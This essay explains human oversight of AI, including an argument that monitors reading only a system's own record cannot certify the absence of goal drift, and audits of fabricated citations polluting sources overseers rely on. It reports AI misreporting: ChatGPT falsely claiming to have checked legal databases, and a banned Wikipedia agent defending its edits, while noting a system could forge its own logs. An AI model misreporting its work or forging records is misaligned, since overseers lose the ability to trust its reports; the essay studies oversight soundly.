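# Trusted reference points for human oversight of AI when shared knowledge degrades

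## Why an overseer needs a reference outside the system

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) is the supervision of an AI system by people who can correct or stop it. An overseer, who may be a person or an institution, has to judge whether the system did what it should have done. Overseers usually compare its output with something they already trust, such as the published literature, an encyclopedia, an expert, or a set of test questions with known answers. AI-generated text now enters those sources. As false or untraceable material accumulates in a source, agreement with that source becomes weaker evidence that the system did what it should have. Overseers therefore need to know what a reference point needs for them to keep relying on it.

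### Oversight and Article 14

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. People monitor the system by comparing its behaviour and outputs with benchmarks such as performance thresholds, legal standards or professional norms. They intervene when the comparison shows they need to, by correcting an output, halting a process, escalating a decision or retraining the system. The overseer need not be the system's user. For example, *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) describes a patient who talks to a mental health chatbot while someone else watches the conversation for signs of danger.

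Human oversight can be formally in place and still achieve nothing. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that an overseer needs the power to change what happens, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own actions, and intentions that fit the role. They call the knowledge condition epistemic access, which means the overseer must know that a risk is present and which action would reduce it. An overseer who has a working stop button but cannot tell a good output from a bad one does not meet this condition.

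Overseers have a harder time getting the knowledge they need about AI agents, systems that plan and carry out many steps on their own. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) points out that approving each step would defeat the purpose of using an agent. It proposes that people set rules, values and conditions for escalation before the agent starts, and afterwards inspect the logs and justifications it produced. Much of the evidence they inspect therefore comes from the agent itself.

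In the European Union, oversight is also a legal duty. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers the systems that the Act classes as high-risk. In the consolidated text, which appears on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, such systems must have a design that lets people oversee them effectively while they are in use, with the aim of preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The measures must match the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. The people assigned to the task must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

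- understand the system's capacities and limits and monitor its operation for anomalies;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure.

For remote biometric identification, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some uses in policing, migration, border control and asylum. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, organisations that use high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and must keep the logs under their control for at least six months. These rules do not apply yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*, a statement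 on the amending law, gives new dates of 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products.

The two articles give the overseer abilities, authority and logs. Neither specifies what outside evidence the overseer should compare an output with, although some judgments depend entirely on that evidence.

### A citation that may not exist

Suppose an AI system writes a report whose bibliography contains an entry with authors, a title, a journal and a year. The paper may exist, or the system may have made it up. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) uses this case to explain when oversight needs outside help. The entry could look equally complete either way, so a checker who reads only the report cannot tell whether the paper exists. Its existence is a fact about the published literature, so a search of that literature can settle the question.

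Errors of this kind do get published, including in biomedical papers. Li and colleagues describe a report by the consultancy Deloitte, published by the Australian government, that contained a made-up quotation from a federal court judgment. The made-up quotation became publicly known only after a university researcher alerted the media.

Li and colleagues use *reference information* to mean the trusted information against which someone compares a system's behaviour. Their examples are an authenticated identity, reliable labels and an authorised specification. An *anchor* is the point where reference information, or the standard that people have authorised for judging the system, enters the process. In the citation case, the result of the catalogue search is reference information, and the step of consulting the catalogue is the anchor.

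### Two runs, one record

Li and colleagues call the general argument Proposition 1. They state it for goal drift, which occurs when the goal a system actually pursues departs from the goal that an authorised person or institution set for it. The argument has four steps.

1. Let σ stand for the system's complete internal record: every input, intermediate state, output and log that it can read. Let *E* stand for the environment, the facts of the world in which the system acts.
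2. Assume that two runs are possible, (σ, *E*) and (σ, *E*′), with exactly the same record. In the first the system kept to its goal, and in the second it did not.
3. Let a monitor *M* read the record and nothing else. Its verdict is then a function of the record, *M*(σ), and it gives the same verdict on both runs.
4. A monitor that certifies the absence of drift must answer "no drift" whenever there is none and only then. That requires different verdicts on the two runs, and *M* has one verdict for both. It is wrong about one of them.

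For the citation, σ is the report together with everything the system logged while writing it. In *E* the paper exists, and in *E*′ it does not. The formal example in *The Ineliminable Anchor* is about an agent's actions instead. A coding agent must update a particular service, which it can reach only through an alias, a label that another part of the infrastructure resolves. If the alias points to the wrong service but the agent receives the same responses it would have received from the right one, the logs of the faulty and correct runs are identical. Authenticated information about the target's identity removes the ambiguity.

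Adding monitors does not help if they all read the same record. When two runs produce the same record, each monitor gives both runs the same verdict, and so does a vote or any other combination of the monitors. Mahran (2026) proves more generally, in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, that an added monitor sharpens an evaluation only if it separates cases that no existing monitor separates.

A second reader may still catch what the first overlooked. The two people who confirm a biometric match, for example, can correct each other's lapses of attention. But if the images of two different people are indistinguishable, a second reader can't tell them apart from the images alone, whereas a fingerprint or an alibi might help.

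The argument is elementary, as Canale (2026) notes in *The Last Human Gate*, which applies it to software that reviews company projects. Canale's version also covers monitors that answer partly at random, because such a monitor gives each answer with the same probability whenever its observations are the same. The paper's test case has two project files whose 26 Word documents contain identical text. The files differ in a separate data file that holds the result of the supplier's background check, and because of that difference, one project should be approved and the other sent back for rework. A reviewer who reads only the Word documents cannot get both decisions right.

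The assumption in step 2 is the hard part. Li and colleagues require anyone who applies the proposition to establish that such a pair of runs can occur in the deployment in question. Showing that someone outside the system set the goal is not enough. The pair is easy to produce for the citation, because anyone can type the same line of text whether or not the paper exists. Other judgments may have no such pair.

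The proposition also rules out only perfect certification, with no false alarms and no misses. A monitor of the record can still be useful on average. If invented entries tended to have odd page ranges, a program could learn to flag them, and its designers could measure how often it was right. Li and colleagues accept such statistical monitoring but note that it depends on reference labels. In this example, someone must have looked up a sample of the citations to learn which were real, so the designers already relied on outside information when they built and tested the monitor.

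### When the record is enough

Many questions about the report need no outside reference. A program can check from the text alone whether each citation has an entry in the bibliography, whether the figures in a table add up to the stated total, and whether any entry is dated later than the report. In each case the verdict can be computed from the record, so two runs with the same record must have the same verdict, and the assumption in step 2 fails. *The Ineliminable Anchor* puts proof checking and code compilation in this class. People must still examine the specification, since a program can satisfy one that does not match what anyone wanted, so the anchor is needed at the design stage instead of during the run.

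*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) applies a similar test to legal oversight. A record is adequate if the legal determination can be computed from it. Some determinations concern a relation between runs, such as whether a system treats two similar job applicants alike, and the record of one run will not generally settle them. In such cases, the overseer may need a second record, or knowledge of how the system works, before needing anything from the wider world.

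The answer also depends on what counts as part of the record. Li and colleagues decide this in advance and include any observation the system can read. Suppose the system searched a catalogue while writing the report, and its log contains the catalogue's reply. If the reply is authentic and the catalogue is accurate, an overseer can tell from the record whether the paper exists, because reference information entered the record during the run. But if the system could have written that line of the log itself, the same record could come from a run where the paper exists or one where it doesn't, and the overseer can't tell which.

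Li and colleagues give an exact condition for when added information, *Z*, is enough. The record and *Z* together allow a correct verdict if and only if every two possible runs with the same record and the same *Z* also have the same verdict. A complete and accurate catalogue meets this condition for the citation. A catalogue that has picked up an entry for the invented paper does not, because the paper is listed whether it is real or invented. Consulting that catalogue takes the overseer outside the system but doesn't help them judge the citation.

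### Information, and not necessarily a person

Proposition 1 shows that a monitor needs information it lacks, but not that a human must supply it. A database, a sensor or a second program with access to the literature could do so. As Canale observes, the obstruction applies to a human reader as much as to a model. An expert who has only the report, and remembers no literature that would help, faces the same limit as a model monitoring that record. The proof does not assume that the monitor is a computer, so greater intelligence or unlimited computing power would not overcome the obstruction.

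Li and colleagues do say that human judgment cannot be eliminated, but that claim rests on a separate argument about who has the authority to set and revise a system's goals. They allow that software can carry out a check once designers have validated it. They also warn that a human check may not be effective, citing a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. Having a person review an output satisfies a rule that requires human review, but it meets the need identified by the proposition only if that person has or can obtain something that the record lacks.

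### How much a reference tells

Outside information seldom settles a question, so it helps to measure how strongly it supports or undermines a claim. The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* defines "likelihood" in this technical sense as how strongly a hypothesis predicts the data.

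Hypothetical numbers can illustrate the earlier case of the doubtful citation. Suppose a catalogue search finds 90 of every 100 real papers. It also returns a match for 2 of every 100 invented papers, because some invented titles resemble real ones. The likelihood ratio of a successful search is then 90/2, or 45. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the updated odds, as in LessWrong's *Likelihood ratio*. An overseer who began with odds of 1 to 1 that the paper exists should now hold odds of 45 to 1, a probability of about 98%. If the catalogue deteriorates until it lists 30 of every 100 invented papers, the ratio drops to 3, and the same successful search supports a probability of only 75%.

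A ratio of 1 means that the evidence is equally probable either way and should change nobody's mind. The neat bibliography entry has a ratio close to 1 if the system formats invented papers as well as real ones. Proposition 1 states only that the record cannot give certainty, because its ratio is neither zero nor infinite if both runs have some chance of occurring. How much a reference improves on the record depends on how differently it behaves when the claim is true and when it is false.

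People in three fields have considered what to rely on when they cannot check everything themselves. Philosophers who study testimony, or statements meant to inform others, ask when a person may believe something because someone else has the evidence for it. Computer security engineers build on trust anchors, a narrower notion than the anchor defined above. A trust anchor is an authority, represented by a public key for checking digital signatures, that engineers assume is trustworthy without deriving that trust from anything else. Researchers who evaluate AI systems assemble ground-truth datasets and score a system's outputs against them. These datasets are collections of items with answers that the researchers treat as correct.

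## How AI-generated material weakens the sources people check

*Source degradation* occurs when unsuitable material enters a source and makes it less valuable as evidence. AI-generated text can cause this by adding false content, content that isn't based on any observation, or copies that look like independent confirmation. One web page can have all three problems, but they call for different checks. A reader can expose an invented court ruling by searching for it, but no search may reveal that a plausible paragraph was never researched.

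### How much a match is worth

Suppose a source contains 90% of the true claims that an overseer might look up and 5% of the false ones. Finding a claim there has a likelihood ratio of 90/5, or 18, so an overseer who gave the claim a 50% chance beforehand should now give it about 95%. If false material then enters the source until it contains 45% of the false claims, the ratio drops to 2, and finding the claim raises the overseer's belief from 50% to only 67%. The source still contains all the true claims it had before, so a regular user may notice no change.

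A failed search loses less of its value as evidence than a match does. The original source lacks 10% of the true claims and 95% of the false ones, so finding nothing lowers a 50% belief to about 10%. The degraded source lacks 10% of the true claims and 55% of the false ones, and finding nothing still lowers the belief to about 15%. An overseer can therefore still use a fairly degraded source to reject claims after a match has stopped being a good reason to accept one.

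The 5% and 45% are shares of the false claims in circulation, not the share of the source that is false. A catalogue that listed 100 million real papers and 100,000 invented ones would be 99.9% real. But if AI systems had invented 200,000 titles in all, the catalogue would list half of them, and a match for a doubtful title would have a likelihood ratio of 2 at most. Published audits mostly report how much of a source is false, so nobody can use their figures directly to calculate the ratio.

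### Invented papers in the scientific literature

False content is easiest to count in scientific references, because a cited paper either exists or doesn't. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from 2020 to 2025. Their program searched for each title in an index built from two large research catalogues and found 95.1% of them. They then used a language model to discard entries that were not academic works, corrected titles that the program had extracted badly, and searched again, which left 1.54% unmatched. Finally, they checked those on Google Scholar.

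Real references can fail such a search too, for example when a journal is obscure, so Zhao and colleagues do not claim that any particular reference was invented. The share of references with no match had been fairly stable until ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. They treated that earlier share as ordinary error and counted only the increase above it.

| Collection | References checked | Estimated invented share, August 2025 | Estimated invented references that month |
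|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv (preprints in mathematics, physics and computing) | 44.1 million | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv (preprints in biology) | 21.2 million | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN (working papers in social science, law and the humanities) | 26.8 million | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central (biomedical journal articles, 10% sample) | 19.2 million | 0.27% | 8,140 |

An estimated 146,932 invented references appeared in papers in 2025, assuming the trend up to August continued through December. Many more papers than before contain one or a few, but papers whose references are mostly unmatched remain rare.

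Moderation and peer review removed only some of the invented references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of those submitted to arXiv got past its moderators, who do not systematically check reference lists. They also checked the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references, and found that 85.3% of the invented references were still present. Publication in a journal therefore gives readers little protection against this error.

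A second audit covers biomedicine alone. In *Fabricated citations*, a letter to *The Lancet*, Topaz, Roguin and Gupta (2026) report 4,046 invented references in 2,810 papers, out of almost 2.5 million papers in PubMed Central. In 2023, one paper in 2,828 had at least one invented reference. By 2025 the share had risen to one in 458, and over the first seven weeks of 2026 it reached one in 277. For those seven weeks, the letter also reports 56.9 invented references per 10,000 papers. One paper in 277 is about 36 in 10,000, so an affected paper had 1.6 invented references on average.

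These numbers are far lower than the estimate by Zhao and colleagues for the same archive. Topaz and colleagues checked about 39 references per paper, so their early 2026 rate comes to roughly 0.015% of references, against 0.27% for Zhao and colleagues. Much of the gap probably arises because Topaz and colleagues examined only references with an identifier from PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers, and a paper that doesn't exist will often have no identifier. In a blind check of 500 entries by three reviewers, 91% of the references their system called invented really were. They did not measure what share of all invented references the system caught. The higher estimate also has a weakness, because the excess would grow if authors began citing more real work that the catalogues miss.

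Both audits show a steep rise from mid-2024, and narrower studies also show an increase. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) found invented references in 0.28% of papers at three computational linguistics conferences in 2024 and 2.59% in 2025. Corrections have not kept up. When Topaz and colleagues did their audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers it identified, according to Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026).

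### Text with no observation behind it

An invented reference also leaves the claim it was meant to support without evidence. A claim can lack evidence even when every reference is real. An encyclopedia is useful for checking because readers can trace its claims through the footnotes to someone who measured, witnessed or read something. Generated text can have correctly formatted footnotes that don't connect its claims to any such person.

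Wiki Education, an organisation that helps students and academics edit Wikipedia, checked whether sources supported the claims in its own participants' work. It ran 3,078 articles created since 2022 through an AI detector called Pangram, which flagged 178. Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* reports that only 7% of the flagged articles cited sources that did not exist, but more than two-thirds failed verification, meaning that a reader who opened the cited source could not find the claim there. A program that checks only whether each source exists, as the citation audits did, would have missed most of these failures. Zhao and colleagues say that real citations that don't support the claims they are attached to are more common than invented ones, and that reliable ways to detect these mismatches are still being developed.

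Volunteers who clean up Wikipedia see the same problem. *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源* (林, 2026) summarises an October 2026 *IEEE Spectrum* interview with Ellia Lebleu, a co-founder of the clean-up project, and describes one of the project's cases. An article on the beetle *Estola albosignata* contained AI-written passages with German and French references. The references existed but were off topic, and the French one was about a different organism.

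On the French-language Wikipedia, the problem is in the cited sources themselves. The news outlet Next has listed about 20,000 French-language news sites that it considers largely AI-generated. According to LaLIST's *Sites d'infos générés par IA* (2026), Wikipedia had more than 30,000 references to 2,187 of those sites in November 2026. A footnote to one of them may pass the test that the beetle article failed, because the cited page exists and contains the claim. Readers would have to ask where the site got it. The 30,000 figure isn't a count of errors, since a generated site may repeat accurate news and Next may have misclassified some sites. Volunteers have set aside December 2026 to remove references to 31 of the sites, one site a day.

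The English-language Wikipedia responded by restricting the use of AI to write articles. A November 2025 guideline said that editors should not use language models to generate new articles from scratch (quoted in Willison, 2025). In March 2026, the community banned adding text from AI chatbots to articles, with exceptions for AI-assisted translation and minor copyediting (Wiki Education, *Generative AI and Wikipedia*, 2026).

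It is hard to tell how much such rules achieve. Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff found in *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* that detectors flagged over 5% of new English articles in 2024, before either rule existed. They had set the detectors to flag only 1% of articles from before the release of GPT-3.5, so most of the 5% is unlikely to be false alarms. Among Wiki Education's students, the flagged share peaked in spring 2025 and has since fallen to just above 10%. The decline began when Wiki Education started to email students whose text Pangram had flagged, before the March 2026 ban. The organisation also says it has no good way to assess how much AI text the detector misses, so some students may have become better at disguising it.

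AI-generated material has also reached reference material on AI oversight. Wikipedia editors banned an AI agent that had been adding articles, and 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* quotes a blog post in which the agent listed "Scalable Oversight" among those it had written. The agent maintained that its edits cited verifiable sources.

### Copies that look like confirmation

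In 2008 a 17-year-old American made up the name "Brazilian aardvark" for the coati, a long-nosed relative of the raccoon, and added it to Wikipedia. *从“双头虾”到一万张鸟类贴纸，“AI泔水”正在污染知识* (孔 and 王, 2026) describes how the name spread. Several news outlets repeated it, and it appeared in a book from the University of Chicago Press. Wikipedia then cited a news report that had repeated the error, which gave the invented name a published source. *The New Yorker* exposed the hoax in 2014.

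This is *circular sourcing*, in which a claim spreads from one source to others, which the original source then cites as evidence. Before the nickname's origin was exposed, a careful reader could have found the name in an encyclopedia, the press and a university press book, all of which traced back to one teenager. Circular sourcing is more dangerous for a claim like a drug dose, which stays unsafe if it is wrong, than for a nickname, which becomes real once enough people repeat it.

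The loop can now run without journalists. Sage Ross, Wiki Education's chief technology officer, told a panel in September 2026 that AI makes it easy to write promotional text in an encyclopedic tone. Wiki Education's *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI* (2026) adds that chatbots take in new Wikipedia edits quickly, which has made even obscure articles a target for manipulation. An overseer who checks a chatbot's claim against Wikipedia may therefore be comparing the claim with the same sentence the chatbot took it from.

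Scholarly catalogues have a similar weakness. Google Scholar can list a work because other papers cite it, even when it has no copy of the work. If a model invents a title and two authors cite it, a third author who looks it up may find an entry. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of such entries, with no link to any real publication. In their own audit, they accepted a title as real if Google Scholar showed that several papers had cited it. An invented title that had spread far enough would pass, so they may have undercounted the invented references that have contaminated the catalogue most.

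Aaron Tay, who heads data services at Singapore Management University's library, warns that repeated summaries and citations can turn one unreliable paper into an apparent consensus, especially through review articles. Topaz and colleagues found 57% more invented references per paper in review articles than in other papers. People often read reviews instead of the original studies, so many will never open the paper where the error started.

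#### Peer reviews written by AI

Peer review is supposed to add a second, independent judgment to the author's. According to *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026), an estimated 21% of the reviews submitted to the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine learning conference, were fully AI-generated. If the author and the reviewer used the same model, the review may repeat the paper's mistakes while appearing to confirm that there are none. The estimate doesn't show whether these reviews caught fewer errors than human ones, and a hurried human reviewer may catch very few.

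Naito also gives a reason to expect human review to become less thorough. Reviewers can review properly only if *V* × *L* ≤ *C*, where *V* is the number of submissions, *L* is the time each one needs and *C* is the reviewers' available time. If a fraction *p* of submissions contain an error and reviewers detect a fraction *d* of those, then *Vp*(1 − *d*) errors get through. For example, if 5% of 1,000 submissions contain an error and reviewers detect 80% of those, ten errors get through. If submissions rise to 1,500 and tired reviewers detect only 60%, 30 errors get through, even though the share of submissions with errors hasn't changed. These figures are hypothetical, but Naito cites a study of more than two million preprints in which authors who adopted language models increased their output by 24% to 89%.

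#### Model collapse

AI systems can themselves learn from copied material. A 2024 study in *Nature*, which 孔 and 王 summarise, found that when models train repeatedly on the output of earlier models, their output gradually loses rare information from the original data and drifts away from that data. Researchers call this *model collapse*. The result holds under particular training conditions. Developers can at least partly avoid those conditions by keeping the original data and reusing it in every round, so that each new model still learns from material that no model produced.

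The references that models suggest already show a milder narrowing. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-4o generated 274,000 references for 10,000 papers. Between 40% and 50% of the references existed, and about 90% of those were among the most-cited 10% of papers in their field. An overseer who used such a list to look for counter-evidence would rarely see a little-known study, even if every entry were real.

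### Why AI authorship is a poor measure of error

The amount of AI-generated text in a source is a poor measure of how much of the source is wrong. According to Wiki Education, Ross told the same panel that current models often get facts right and can point to useful sources, but usually fail to match each statement with the source that supports it. Text that an editor must delete for failing verification may still give an overseer the correct fact, but the overseer cannot quickly tell whether it is accurate.

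Estimates of the amount of AI text also vary with what people count. *L'IA envahit le web moins vite que prévu* (Bada, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center finding that about one web page in ten bears traces of AI, and about one in three since ChatGPT. Europol had feared 90% by 2026. By contrast, the firm Graphite analysed a sample of about 55,400 English-language web articles and found roughly as many AI-written as human-written ones from 2025 on.

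All such estimates depend on detectors. Pangram flagged none of the work that Wiki Education's student participants wrote before ChatGPT's launch, which suggests few false alarms on that kind of text. But people and models use many of the same phrases, and rewording AI-generated text can hide its origin. A high detector score is not sufficient grounds for speedy deletion under the English Wikipedia's rules. A flag can also implicate the wrong person. Some flags on students' work came from AI-generated text already in the articles they were editing.

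People fabricated and miscopied references long before language models. The Brazilian aardvark was a human invention. Topaz and colleagues name paper mills, which sell fraudulent manuscripts, and changes in journal indexing as other possible causes of the rise they found. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), they also cite systematic reviews that found errors in about one in four references in medical articles. Most of those errors are presumably slips in real references, which do less harm than references to papers that don't exist.

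AI can also help find the errors. Both large audits used a language model to sort doubtful references, and neither team could have read 100 million of them. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) describes a simple classifier trained only on the text of references, much like the hypothetical program that looked for odd page ranges. It had an AUC of 0.834 on references from models that were not in its training data, meaning it would rank a random invented reference as more suspicious than a random real one about 83% of the time. Naser first had to check 69,557 generated references against three scholarly databases to train it, so the classifier also depends on outside information.

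Language models do worse when they have to judge on their own whether a citation is valid. *GhostCite* (2026) tested 13 models on this task, and their average accuracy was 38%, below the 50% expected from random guessing. Stronger models have appeared since. The model in the Lancet audit had the narrower task of separating likely fabrications from formatting differences among references that a database comparison had already flagged. The system then searched four databases before it classified any reference as invented.

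### How often are overseers misled?

These studies count what is in the sources, but none followed an overseer who consulted a degraded source and then made a decision. To learn how often people are misled, researchers could give overseers AI outputs whose correctness is known, let them check against sources with different amounts of false material, and record how many bad outputs they approve. They would also need to count the good outputs that overseers reject. Naito cites experiments in which people rated the same content as less accurate when it was labeled "AI-generated", whether or not it was true, so an overseer who has heard about polluted sources may start to dismiss reliable ones.

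The audits also don't measure the proportion of false claims that a source would appear to confirm, which is needed to calculate the likelihood ratio. Researchers could estimate it for references by asking several models for citations, picking out the invented ones, and searching for each in the catalogues that overseers use. Zhao and colleagues' count of unsupported Google Scholar entries comes closest, but it starts from references that were already in papers. An overseer checking new output would also encounter invented references that never reach a paper, which are the majority.

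There is even less evidence of practical harm. Maxim Topaz says some of the invented citations already appear in systematic reviews that inform clinical care. Neither the Lancet letter nor the Columbia announcement reports how many treatment decisions relied on them, or whether removing the citations would have changed any review's conclusion.

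## When relying on a source is warranted

An overseer who looks up a citation in a catalogue seldom checks the catalogue itself. They rely on librarians, publishers and programmers whose work they never see. Philosophers disagree about how much a person must know about a source before relying on it is warranted. Some think the person needs no evidence in the source's favour. Others require reasons to prefer it to its rivals, or someone who can answer for its mistakes.

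### Believing what others have evidence for

John Hardwig opens *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) with a list of things he believes without having evidence for them, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car stalls because of its carburettor. He could imagine gathering the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them. Philosophers use the term *epistemic dependence* for believing something because someone else has the evidence for it, and Hardwig argues that this can be rational.

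1. Person A has evidence for a claim, *p*. Evidence here means anything that counts towards establishing that *p* is true.
2. Person B has no such evidence, and may lack the training to gather it, assess it or even understand it.
3. B does have good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe *p*. B may know, for instance, that A has carried out the necessary inquiry.
4. If reasons of this second kind never justified a belief, a very large share of the beliefs in any complex culture would be irrational, and people would become less rational as their culture learned more.
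5. That is absurd, so B can be rational in believing *p*.

Hardwig goes further and says that B should usually defer to A. B can raise objections, but A is better placed to judge whether they are any good. B may still refuse to defer if A has a stake in the answer, is lying, or is covering for colleagues. B can ask a third person, C, whether A is competent, but B then relies on C.

Experts depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig's main example is a particle physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, which five groups then analysed to isolate 47 events. Many of the authors would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in the paper.

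The chain from B to A must end with someone who has the evidence, however long it becomes. Hardwig observes that most footnotes are appeals to authority, so they are links in such a chain. An invented reference looks like a link, but nobody did the research it cites. B may have had good reasons to think that somebody did, and Hardwig accepts that B's belief can be rational even if A turns out to have had no good reasons. An overseer can therefore meet Hardwig's standard and still approve a false claim.

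Hardwig also holds that B's reasons are not evidence for *p*, because the case for *p* is no stronger after B learns about A than before. Almassi (2007), in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, replies that a good reason to think an expert has good reasons is itself evidence. The likelihood ratio favours Almassi in B's case, because if A is more likely to assert *p* when it is true than when it is false, hearing A assert it should make B more confident. But Hardwig is right about the total evidence, because someone who has already counted A's data shouldn't count B's agreement as extra support.

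In a second paper, from 1991, Hardwig described this kind of trust as at least partly blind. According to Miller and Freiman's *Trust and Distributed Epistemic Labour*, he also doubted that fear of punishment keeps researchers honest, because sanctions for fraud are often absent or ineffective. Miller and Freiman also set out a defence of Hardwig that Miller had published earlier. In it, a scientist relies on a colleague whose data are sound in one case and defective in another. The scientist has the same evidence of the colleague's trustworthiness in both cases, yet gains knowledge only in the first, so the difference must lie in the colleague's data. Li and colleagues' two runs with a single record have the same structure. More scrutiny of the colleague's reputation would not tell the scientist's two cases apart either.

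### A default of belief

Tyler Burge's *Content Preservation* (1993) puts a lighter burden on the listener. Its Acceptance Principle, as Graham (2016), in *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony*, restates it, entitles a person to accept what someone presents as true, provided they understand it and have no stronger reasons against it. If a stranger says she grew up in Spokane, her listener may believe her without first collecting evidence that she is honest. Graham reduces Burge's argument for the principle to two premises and a conclusion:

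1. An intelligible statement is a sign of a rational source.
2. A rational source is a sign of truth.
3. So an intelligible statement is a sign of truth.

Each sign is defeasible, meaning that contrary evidence can cancel it. Lying is a difficulty for the second premise, because a rational person may gain by it. Burge answers that reason has the function of presenting the truth, whatever the speaker's interests. Lying conflicts with that function, so a listener may presume sincerity until something suggests a special motive to lie. Graham accepts the principle for the sake of argument but doubts this defence, because a thing can have a function without performing it reliably. For example, the mechanism that makes rabbits flee has the function of detecting danger, but most of its alarms may be false.

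Generated text gives a reason to doubt the first premise. *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025), a forum essay, argues that readers care about the mind that produced the words and that text from language models has no such mind behind it. If so, a fluent sentence is a poor sign of a rational source when readers can't tell who or what wrote it. One could still defend the premise by counting capable AI systems as rational. Graham notes that Burge's argument covers any rational source, including a Martian or "an intelligent blob". But an overseer would then need grounds for the second premise, and would have to find out how often the system presents the truth.

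Reasons for doubt can also become common. For Burge, the entitlement depends on reliability in *normal conditions*, roughly those in which people acquired the ability to understand what others tell them. On Graham's reading, listeners keep the entitlement after conditions change, as long as they have no reason to think the change has happened. An overseer who has never heard of invented references may therefore be entitled to believe a catalogue full of them, but is no less likely to be mistaken.

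Overseers who have read the audits have reason to doubt references, but how much depends on where a reference comes from. Zhao and colleagues' estimate for PubMed Central in August 2025 implies that a reference picked at random has a 99.7% chance of being real, so an overseer can still reasonably trust it by default. But at most half of the references that GPT-4o suggested existed, so an overseer has no such default reason to trust them.

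Deciding whether to rely on a reference is hard when its origin is unknown. Suppose half of such references come from papers like those in PubMed Central and half from a model whose references exist 45% of the time. Each reference then has about a 72% chance of being real. An overseer who can't tell which source a reference came from has to treat those from the papers with as much suspicion as those from the model.

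### Signs of expertise and the cost of faking them

A default of belief is also no help when two sources contradict each other, as Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, points out. The listener may start out entitled to believe either one but can't believe both. Goldman thinks that Hardwig gave up too early in calling the layperson's trust blind. Someone who hears a difficult mathematical claim should give it more credit from a mathematics professor than from a nine-year-old, even if they can't follow the proof. A novice who lacks an expert's reasons may still have reasons to think that this expert has better ones than a rival. Goldman lists five places to look for them:

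- the arguments the experts give, and how well each answers the other;
- agreement from other experts;
- appraisals by people who know the field, including formal credentials;
- the experts' interests and biases;
- their track records.

AI makes some of these signs of reliability easier to produce. An overseer learns nothing from a sign that an unreliable source can display as easily as a reliable one.

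#### Arguments and agreement

A novice usually can't judge an expert's premises, so Goldman suggests watching how the debate goes. If one expert answers every objection and the other never manages to, the first probably knows more. Quick, smooth replies may also suggest mastery, but Goldman warns that coached witnesses can give them too. He cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer, who observed that a convincing demeanour is hard to rely on where people pay well for it. Language models provide that demeanour at almost no cost. Magnus's *On trusting chatbots* discusses how readers also treat the fact that someone writes like a physicist as some reason to believe what they write about physics. A chatbot can write like a physicist on any topic in physics, even when it is wrong.

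Agreement is just as easy to imitate. Goldman gives agreement among experts weight only to the extent that they might have disagreed if the claim were false. One person with a language model can produce many articles and comments in different voices that all make the same claim, whether or not it is true.

#### Credentials and interests

How hard a credential is to fake depends on where the overseer checks it. A model can put "professor of cardiology" under any text, but it can't easily get a name onto a medical licensing register whose keepers check applicants, so the overseer has to consult the register and ignore the byline. Magnus recounts what can happen otherwise. In 2023 a court in the United States fined two lawyers for citing judicial opinions that ChatGPT had made up. When one of them asked ChatGPT to confirm that the cases existed, it produced a false assurance as easily as it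 had produced the citations, claiming to have verified the cases in legal databases when it had no access to any.

Goldman regards a source's interests as relatively easy for an outsider to discover. He cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions but only 5% of those with drug company sponsors did. Readers who know who paid for a report can take that difference into account. AI-generated text makes such interests easier to hide, because a company can have a model write a neutral-sounding article and publish it under an invented name. Hiding them is harder where publishers verify authors and funders. Goldman worries more about a bias shared by a whole field, since outsiders can hardly see it and the field's own experts may not mention it.

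#### Track records

Goldman thinks that track records may be the novice's best evidence, because an outsider can often see whether a prediction came true or a repair worked. A record that someone else kept from before the outcomes were known is much harder to fake than a history of success that the source reports itself. Even a genuine record may mislead an overseer about an AI system because, as Magnus points out, developers alter chatbots between uses, and the quality of the answers varies with the topic and wording of the question. The overseer therefore needs a record of how the current version has performed on the relevant kind of question.

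### Does it take an expert to choose one?

Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, accepts that Goldman's criteria are the right ones and that people do use them. Levy objects that the criteria can't help a novice who doesn't already know whom to trust, because applying them well enough to settle a real dispute takes expertise the novice lacks.

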